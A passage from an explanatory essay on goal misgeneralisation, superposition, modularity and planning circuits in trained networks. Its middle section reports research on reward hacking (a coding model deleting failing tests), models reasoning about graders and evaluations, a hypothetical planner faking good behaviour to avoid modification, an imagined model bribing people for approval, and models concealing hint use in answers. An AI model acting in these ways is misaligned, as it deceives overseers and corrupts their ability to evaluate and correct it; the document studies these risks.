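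It isn't clear whether the agent ignored the coin completely. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still run into it sometimes, and Langosco and colleagues found that theirs missed it less often than such an agent would. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score, which suggests it was reaching coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) also reports a small advantage for a standard agent, but gives skill at avoiding monsters and lava as a plausible explanation.

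One agent can learn more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues changed the wall at the end of the level so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

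In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

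Shah and colleagues found that an agent can keep pursuing a proxy even when its input shows that the proxy is failing. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a guide that knew the order. When they replaced the guide with one that always went the wrong way, the agent followed it even though it could see its rewards turning negative, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

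They also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two variables in an expression and then evaluates it. When the expression had no variables, as in 6 + 2, the model still output "What's 6?" before the answer. The misleading examples here were in the prompt, not the training data.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their cases to produce the failure, so the cases don't show how common it is. Running right is presumably easier than finding a coin, and an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so both proxies may have been easier to learn than the intended goal. But nobody varied how much computation these agents could use, so the cases don't isolate the effect of limited computation. The bird experiment did vary computation, but with hand-written planners. Together, the cases and the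 bird experiment make the argument plausible for trained networks but don't test it directly.

### How much counterevidence training needs

Small changes to the training data often fix the problem. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level and got agents that found it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, but these agents needed more variety. They kept using the corner as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

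*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains mathematically why rare counterexamples may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1, and that the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can end with any agent whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can produce this one whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. As an invented example, suppose training gets within 0.02 of the best average and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. Training could then produce an agent that ignores the cheese, which would do badly if the cheese was usually elsewhere after deployment. The proof shows that this outcome is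 possible, but not how likely it is.

They propose a training method in which an adversary looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an agent trained to within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal by this standard also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mixture of the levels. Current methods only approximate this ideal. In experiments, these methods produced more robust agents than ordinary training did, but the agents still sometimes pursued the proxy. The method also assumes that the developer can generate levels that reveal when an agent is pursuing the proxy, and can score them correctly.

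It would help to know in advance which proxy an agent will learn. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned the colour rather than the shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, giving most of the agents two training stages with different targets, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects.

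The agents' choices were systematic. Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they hadn't used for fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' argument that what a network learns next depends on what it already has.

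### Whether capable models aim at the score

Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp, but a planner that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants the lamp on or one that wants the reward itself.

A capable system might therefore end up pursuing its score instead of a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that with enough training in varied environments, a planner will eventually have to represent the base objective in full. This may also be easier for language models than it would have been for early humans, who could not read about genes, because language models learn from text that describes how developers train and grade them. In the example with a budget of 100 units, direct pursuit beats the proxy once the inference takes fewer than 19 units,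 down from 70.

But a system can represent the objective it is scored on without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a planner can learn this base objective as a belief about the world while keeping its own goal, and that it might then behave well in training only to avoid being modified.

Pursuing the score is also different from doing what the developer wants. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, as when a coding model deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding model that learns to want people to click "merge" on its work. At first the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, but a far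 more capable model might steal money and bribe people to click. They call the details of this story quite implausible, but know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that we shouldn't assume trained agents will seek reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and this works even if the agent doesn't represent reward, let alone want it.

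One reply is that training will favour a system that understands its grader, because it will outscore one that doesn't wherever the grader rewards something other than the intended task. But training can strengthen only behaviour that the system tries, so an agent that never tries to exploit its grader won't learn to. The reply is stronger for models that can reason about how graders work, since they are more likely to try exploiting them.

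The behaviour of the agent that followed the bad guide supports Turner's view. The agent received its past rewards as input, so if it had wanted reward, it would have had strong reason to stop following the guide. But it knew nothing about training, so its behaviour is weak evidence about systems that do.

Reward hacking isn't good evidence of reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of CoinRun, in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in training was A. The model learned to pursue the position of the answer, a proxy that takes very little computation. Choosing A earns full marks without any knowledge of the subject or the grader.

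Models that reason explicitly about their graders are better evidence for the reply to Turner. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that recent models reason about whether they are in training or an evaluation, and about what a likely grader would reward. This shows that models can represent the score, though they might use that knowledge for something other than raising it.

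Someone who reads only a model's answers can miss such reasoning. *Measuring Reward Hacking* cites an experiment by Young (2026), who gave reasoning models misleading hints about test questions. When a model followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases and only in its answer in 0.5%.

Researchers could test for reward-seeking by changing what the grader accepts while keeping the user's request the same. A model that pursues its score should adapt to each new grader, including ones not used in training, while a model that has learned a particular trick should keep using it after it stops working.

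The training score can't replace such a test, because a model may behave differently on tasks that it doesn't associate with training. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model they built. They first taught it to answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice answered questions labelled "A" and refused questions labelled "B", and Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. They then rewarded the model only for correct answers to the A questions. Its accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, because it almost always answered as Alice.

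In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers to those questions but not to questions from 2026 or 2027. Further training on questions from 2026 still didn't improve its answers to those from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues installed these behaviours deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

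## When efficiency makes computations overlap and when it separates them

Scarce resources also affect how a system's computations share the brain, circuit or network that runs them. An engineer usually gives each job its own part so she can test or replace it without disturbing the rest. Natural selection and gradient descent act on the whole system's performance, so one part that does three jobs scores as well as three parts that do one job each, and better if parts are scarce.

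### Parts that do several jobs

The biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer in his 1977 essay "Evolution and Tinkering". A tinkerer uses whatever is lying around, whereas an engineer works from a plan with materials chosen for the purpose. One of his examples was the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger gullet surface did better, and pouches in the gullet eventually evolved into lungs. Food and air still share the throat, which is why people can choke.

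*Multistability and metastability* uses "multifunctionality" for one structure having several roles, and describes it as the complement of *degeneracy*, in which different structures do the same job. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that degeneracy is found throughout biology, from the genetic code to human communication. It differs from redundancy, which *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* defines as having several identical components for one function. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives an example of degeneracy from Eve Marder's work on a small group of neurons that produces a steady rhythm. Two simulated versions of this circuit had completely different ion channels and connections but fired in the same pattern. Recordings from real animals also showed the same rhythm despite differences in structure.

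According to *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, Edelman considered degeneracy, in which different mechanisms do the same job, both a prerequisite for natural selection and an inevitable outcome of it. It would be an outcome because selection doesn't favor either of two circuits that produce the same rhythm equally efficiently. *Degeneracy* argues that having two ways to do a job makes organisms more robust and better able to evolve later, even though it may look wasteful. A fault that disables one mechanism may spare a different one, whereas identical copies share the same weaknesses.

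Selection can make use of physical side effects, as an electronic circuit from 1996 shows. Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock. Thompson then held cells at a constant value, one after another, to see which ones mattered. Some mattered even though no wired path led from them to the output, so they must have influenced the other cells through a physical side effect, such as the shared power supply. An engineer would avoid such effects because they vary from chip to chip, but the circuit's score depended only on its output. One circuit can't show whether the shortage of cells caused this. Testing that would take experiments that vary how much a system has to fit into a given space.

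### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports such experiments on very small neural networks. A *feature* here is a property of the input, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout. Two neurons output two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a plane. The network represents each feature as a direction on this plane, and the point moves in that direction when the feature is present. The network reads the feature back by measuring how far the point lies along that direction.

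If two directions are at right angles, moving along one doesn't change the value along the other. But a plane has room for only two such directions, so a network with two neurons and five features must either leave out three features or let the directions overlap. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions, is called *superposition*.

Suppose the network spaces its five directions evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbours are then 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the five readings are

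$$1,\quad \cos 72^\circ \approx 0.31,\quad \cos 144^\circ \approx -0.81,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.31$$

The network therefore gets a false signal of 0.31 for each of the two neighbours, which is called *interference*. The networks in these experiments end by replacing negative numbers with zero, which removes both readings of −0.81. The network can also remove the two readings of 0.31 by subtracting a fixed amount from every reading before this step. If it also makes its directions about 20% longer to compensate, the readings are exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

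This works as long as only one feature is present. If two neighbouring features are present, the network outputs 1.45 for each instead of 1. If two features that are not neighbours are present, it detects neither and outputs 0.45 for the absent feature between them.

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, then when a given feature is present, at least one of the other four is too about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If each is present half the time, the figure is 94%. The table compares the pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and always guesses the average for the other three. It gives the squared error, summed over the five features and averaged over inputs, when every feature is equally important and is either fully present or absent.

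| How often each feature is present | Two features stored separately | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 50% of the time | 0.75 | 1.51 |

Overlap is much better for rare features and much worse for common ones. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that learned their directions through training, using five features that differed in importance. When features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The members of a pair interfere only when both are present, because otherwise the absent one gets a negative reading, which the network sets to zero. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a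 pentagon.

They also found that networks can compute with overlapping features, at least in simple cases such as taking absolute values. They suggested that real networks might be noisily simulating much larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron. But they warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### From two dimensions to thousands

Language models have far more to store than they have dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Overlap does less damage there than on a plane, because a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles. If $\nu$ directions of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap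 by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}}$$

or more. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this comes to about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. Features still have to be rare, since small amounts of interference add up. With typical overlaps of 0.03 and random signs, a hundred other features present at once would shift a reading by about 0.3.

Liu and colleagues trained a version of the toy network with up to 10,240 features and used weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to control how much the features overlapped. With a strong penalty, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss depended on how often the missing ones occurred. With a weak penalty, or one that kept the weights from shrinking, it stored nearly all of them in superposition. Its loss was then lower and, for a wide range of feature frequencies, fell in inverse proportion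 to the number of dimensions. They report that four families of open language models also fit this pattern, which they take as evidence that superposition is an important reason why larger models do better. However, their toy network only stores and recovers features, and it leaves out the layers where a language model does most of its computing.

To show superposition, researchers have to show that the directions representing features overlap. Finding a neuron that responds to two features is not enough. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two features stored at right angles, one per neuron. If we rotate both directions by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

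### When connections cost something

Shortage of neurons favours overlap. Does shortage of wiring favour it too? Simulations of evolution suggest that it has the opposite effect.

Without such a shortage, simulated evolution usually produces tangled designs. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that designs without separate modules are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score higher. Even simulations that start from a modular design soon lose the modules, because there are so many ways to add a connection between two modules that at least one nearly always improves the score. Yet brains, cells and bodies have many fairly independent parts, so something must counteract this tendency in nature.

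In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed that modularity evolves because each connection in an animal's network takes material and energy to build and maintain. They evolved some networks only to perform well, and others both to perform well and to economize on connections. The second group became significantly more modular and adapted faster to new tasks.

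One of the tasks used a simple artificial retina. The network had to detect objects on the left and right sides and report, for example, whether there was an object on both. A network can judge each side separately and combine the two answers at the end. Suppose a layer connects eight inputs to eight neurons. Full wiring takes 64 connections, but two separate halves, each with four inputs and four neurons, take only 32. If the number of connections doesn't affect the score, the extra 32 can stay even when they contribute almost nothing. If each connection lowers the score, selection removes those that don't improve performance enough to make up for it, and the two halves become separate. The task has to be separable for this to work. If the answer depended on comparing every input on the left with every input on the right, cutting the connections between the halves would ruin performance.

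*The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022) reports that the networks evolved with a connection cost also performed better on the retina task. When the task switched between detecting an object on either side and detecting objects on both sides, they needed 12 generations to adapt, compared with 222 for those evolved without the cost. The networks without the cost could have evolved the same wiring, but evolution doesn't always find the best design available, and here the cost apparently led it to better ones.

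Selection in these experiments favored networks with fewer connections because they scored higher immediately, and their adaptability was a by-product. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* suggests that selection for adaptability could then build on this, because it can't start until a population is modular enough to adapt faster. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that penalizing connections also produces networks whose larger modules are made of smaller ones. Without the penalty, this structure didn't evolve even when the task had it.

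### Goals that change in parts

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had produced modules another way, by changing the goal during evolution. In one of their tasks, a circuit received two pairs of inputs. The goal kept switching between reporting whether the inputs differed in both pairs and reporting whether they differed in at least one. A circuit that judged each pair separately had to change only its last step after each switch, while one that didn't might have to change throughout.

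According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, the networks evolved a module for each part of the goal and quickly rewired the connections between modules when the goal changed. The same simulations with a constant goal usually produced networks without modules. Each new goal had to combine the same sub-goals differently, because an unrelated goal would give the old modules no advantage.

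It isn't clear how much modularity in nature comes from such changes. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails with some types of network, and that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this way. According to *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, bacteria in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolisms than those in stable ones, which is some supporting evidence. But the paper offers another explanation that may also apply to these bacteria and doesn't require the goal to keep changing. If one set of genes has to produce a new pattern of activity in some conditions while keeping an old pattern in others, separate modules prevent the two from interfering with each other.

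The causes of modularity can also reinforce one another. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* simulated gene networks that had to add a second pattern of activity to an existing one. Modularity generally increased, and it increased more in networks with fewer connections.

### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether limiting the number of connections would also separate computations in language models. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

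They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks had nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies this information to the place where the text ends. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on its task collapsed.

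The separation was incomplete, since in circuits for harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even when connections are this scarce. A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights could be explained individually, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

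A network of a given size is less capable when it has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues offset this by adding neurons while keeping the number of connections the same, which made the models more capable and easier to understand. But these sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation, in training and in use, than ordinary models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

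Much of this expense comes from the hardware. A brain saves material and energy by leaving out a connection, but the chips that run neural networks multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and usually take as long to multiply by a zero as by any other weight. A developer who wants the most capable model for her budget therefore has no reason to leave connections out, and ordinary training lacks the pressure against connections that Clune and colleagues applied.

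### The same skull, built in two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared networks that behave identically but came from different processes in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each point and outputting its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made mutated offspring of those pictures' networks. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue from. The networks started small and grew over the generations. There was no target picture, and visitors often changed their minds about what they were breeding.

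One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took the final network, rearranged it into regular layers without changing what it computed, and replaced its weights with random ones. They then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly.

Each neuron responds to every point in the picture, so a researcher can draw its responses as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures were an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull did not match until the last layer. When the researchers gradually changed single weights, the mouth opened or an eye winked in the Picbreeder network, while the skull in the trained network became distorted in meaningless ways.

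Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder arrangement a *unified factored representation*, because it stores each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. A *fractured entangled representation* handles the same regularity separately in several places, and these pieces interfere with other computations. They suspect that fractured representations cause superposition. But superposition could also occur without fracture, if a network stored each regularity only once and let their directions overlap to save neurons. The trained skull network had as many neurons as the Picbreeder one, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why only the trained one was fractured.

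The order of discovery may explain the difference. In the skull's lineage, symmetry appeared long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so any change that brought part of the picture closer to the target lowered the loss, whether or not the change was symmetric.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the absence of a fixed target mattered more in the experiment than the method of changing the weights. They cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, who used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were fractured too. The experiment therefore does not show that evolution organises networks better than gradient descent.

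### How far the skull generalises

A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and the comparison also favours Picbreeder. Its visitors could continue only from pictures that produced interesting offspring, so they indirectly selected networks that produced interesting variations. The other network was trained only to reproduce the finished skull. The Picbreeder network also grew gradually, and evolution selected a suitable mathematical function for each neuron, including one that produces symmetry on its own. Comparing a single pair of networks can't show which of these differences mattered.

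Later experiments separated some of these factors. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the special wiring of a Picbreeder network and trained the other weights from scratch. Gradient descent then produced partly symmetrical neurons. They also trained a fully connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its neurons more regular. Three standard methods of cutting it to the same size did not have this effect, so it matters which connections remain as well as how many. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and networks with fewer or more layers did worse.

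They scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed a skull. This score has a weakness, because a weight that hardly affects the picture would also pass.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activity, and rewarded the first for activity that was easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced more regular neurons for a Picbreeder butterfly. A transformer learning modular division grokked in about a twelfth as many of its own training steps with this method and weight decay as with weight decay alone. Gradient descent therefore does not always produce fractured representations.

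Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the internal differences affect later learning. In their simplest experiment, the networks computed the absolute value of a number, which turns −3 into 3. Its graph is a V. A network built by hand can compute it as

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

and a single weight after the addition then sets the slope of both arms. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained this network to flatten the V and steepen it again, but gave it examples only from the right arm. They did the same with networks that had learned the V by gradient descent. After 20 rounds, the hand-built network still had most of its left arm, and the trained networks had lost much more of theirs.

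The hand-built network kept this advantage only if the slope changed in small steps. It forgot more than the trained networks did when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which lacks the V's symmetry. Similarly, Picbreeder networks kept the rest of the skull intact while learning to open its mouth, but not while learning to paint an X on one side. A unified representation therefore helps with changes that fit its structure and can hinder others.

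Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in the answers of language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not have this problem, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from its answers whether it learned one general method of counting or just covered more cases. GPT-3's mistakes are also weak evidence of fracture, because a model could have a single method for adding and sometimes fail to apply it.

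We don't know how fractured large models are. But the skull shows that we can't infer a system's internal organisation from its behaviour, or from the fact that some process selected it. This limits analogies between evolution and AI training. Even if animals have well-separated parts, trained networks may not, because animals use resources to build and maintain connections and their environments kept changing. We also can't conclude that a brain is a patchwork because a network trained on one fixed target is. Open-ended search may not be enough to produce well-separated parts either, since its results also depend on who does the choosing. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors, and got clearly different pictures that struck them as less evocative and diverse. A useful next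 test would be to compare the internal organisation of those networks with that of the originals.

### Which resource is scarce

How efficiency shapes a system's computations therefore depends on what is limited or penalised. When neurons are scarce but connections are not, as in an ordinary language model, storing rare features in overlapping directions is efficient. Gao and colleagues' models have plenty of neurons but few connections, so it is more efficient for each neuron to have a few inputs and one function. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, penalising large weights made the network drop rare features instead of overlapping them.

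A shortage of neurons can push features into overlapping directions, but having plenty doesn't guarantee separation. Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks, with connections so weak that the pictures did not change. The more they added, the more the networks forgot during later training. They believe gradient descent used the new neurons for local fixes that ignored the existing structure. With spare neurons, training can thus solve the same problem twice.

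Limited time can also lead to duplication. For example, a transformer needs copies of a routine in several layers to use it repeatedly in a single pass. However, Do and colleagues found that more layers are not always better. A deeper network can reuse an earlier result at more steps, but it also has more layers in which to build another version of that result.

Separate parts make a system easier to adapt later, but this favours them only if adaptability affects which systems survive. Kashtan and Alon's circuits faced a new goal every few generations, so those that adapted slowly were less likely to survive. Picbreeder's visitors also selected for adaptability when they continued from pictures that varied in interesting ways. Ordinary training scores a network on a fixed objective, and being easy to modify afterwards doesn't improve that score.

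### Overlapping features and tangled goals

A network with overlapping features does not necessarily have messy goal-directedness, in which goals are hard to separate from beliefs and skills. Messiness depends on the role these play in the network's decisions, and overlap is only a fact about how the network stores them.

The network trained on random taxi routes has overlapping features, so its stored intersections interfere with one another. Its goal is still separable, since researchers could redirect the network by changing its goal compass.

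A system can also have separate computations but no single setting for its objective. Imagine a heating system with a thousand separate circuits, each of which applies one rule, such as "if it is Monday morning and the hall is below 18 degrees, open valve 6". No two circuits share a part, and an engineer could understand each one in a minute. But the system has no temperature dial, so she would have to rewrite rules throughout it to make the building two degrees warmer.

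Overlap makes a separable goal harder to find and to edit without side effects. In the pentagon, moving the point one unit along a feature's direction also changes the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31 each. If one of the five features were the network's goal, editing it could disturb two unrelated features. A researcher might then see the network's skills get worse and conclude that the goal was part of those skills. She could first compensate for the interference and check whether the skills recover.

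## What researchers have found inside networks trained to play, plan and calculate

Arguments about efficiency suggest when training should produce search rather than stored rules. To find out which it produced, researchers have to examine a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output as it processes an input. They mostly use probing and causal intervention.

### Reading activations and changing them

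A probe is a small program, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. Suppose we want to know whether a network that plays a board game represents where a certain piece will be in three moves. We record its activations in thousands of positions, note where the piece is three moves later, and train the probe on most of these cases. If the probe predicts accurately on the rest, the activations contain information about where the piece will be.

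The probe may have worked out the answer itself, since the activations also contain the current position. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe given only the raw position, or with one trained on the activations of a network with random weights. Even if the probe outperforms both, the network may not use the information. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that networks trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board even when they had only one layer, but only the deeper networks appeared to use this encoding to make their predictions.

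In a causal intervention, researchers change some of a network's activations and observe how its behavior changes. They may set the activations to zero (*ablation*), replace them with activations from another input (*patching*), or push them in a chosen direction (*steering*). If certain activations hold a plan to go left, changing them to "right" should send the agent right. Intervention is stronger evidence than probing because changing activations that merely correlate with the plan should make no difference.

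Interventions can mislead too. A large enough disturbance will change any network's behaviour, so researchers also need to try random changes of the same size for comparison. And if a network does the same job in two places, changing only one may have no effect.

### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The levels in the following experiments had four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

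In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a type of network called a DRC to play Sokoban by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations over from one move to the next. It played better when it had extra time before its first move, as a planner would, but complicated heuristics might have produced the same behaviour.

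In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside such a network. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe used only the network layer's 32 activations for that square, and these probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board.

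When Bush and colleagues drew the answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, turned out to be blocked, and was replaced by a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did.

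The pictures of growing routes are selected examples, and Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. Their interventions are more convincing. They built levels where the agent could reach the same result by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of the 200 levels of each kind that the agent then solved by the long route.

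| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random, similar size | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From the trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random, similar size | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random patterns often worked in about a third of levels, so disturbing the network explains part of the effect, but not most of it, at least in the third layer. The probes' patterns also changed the rest of the drawn route, as if the network had replanned around the edit.

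### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out the local rules in another DRC network and found that together they carry out something like a search. So even if a sceptic is right that the network described above consists of local rules that react to one another, it could still be searching.

The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of them store routes, which they named *path channels*. A high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later ones. The network can therefore store a plan to push one box right across a square and, later on, another box down across the same square.

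When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because doing this to a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

A route starts when the network's first layers activate path channels next to a box or a target. Sets of weights that Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels* then copy the activation to the neighbouring square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. At a wall, the network puts a negative number in the channel. The same kernels carry it back along the route, which weakens the route and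 lets an alternative grow from an earlier square. Where two routes for a box conflict, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the stronger route is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by altering the network. In a level with a dead end, they made the numbers at the wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They made the same change in situations from 512 levels where a route had faded next to a negative number. This kept the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones, which also receive negative numbers for other reasons. When they removed the weights that let two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

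Taufeeque and colleagues also compared path channels with probes. Editing the box channels made the agent take a different action chosen by the researchers in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for edits based on earlier probes. Editing the channels that store the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, against 20.7% for the probe-based edits. They conclude that the probes had also picked up channels that only correlate with the plan.

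Each pass through the layers extends a route by only a few squares, which helps explain why extra time is useful. The solve rate rises by 4.7% when the network processes the first position ten times before it acts.

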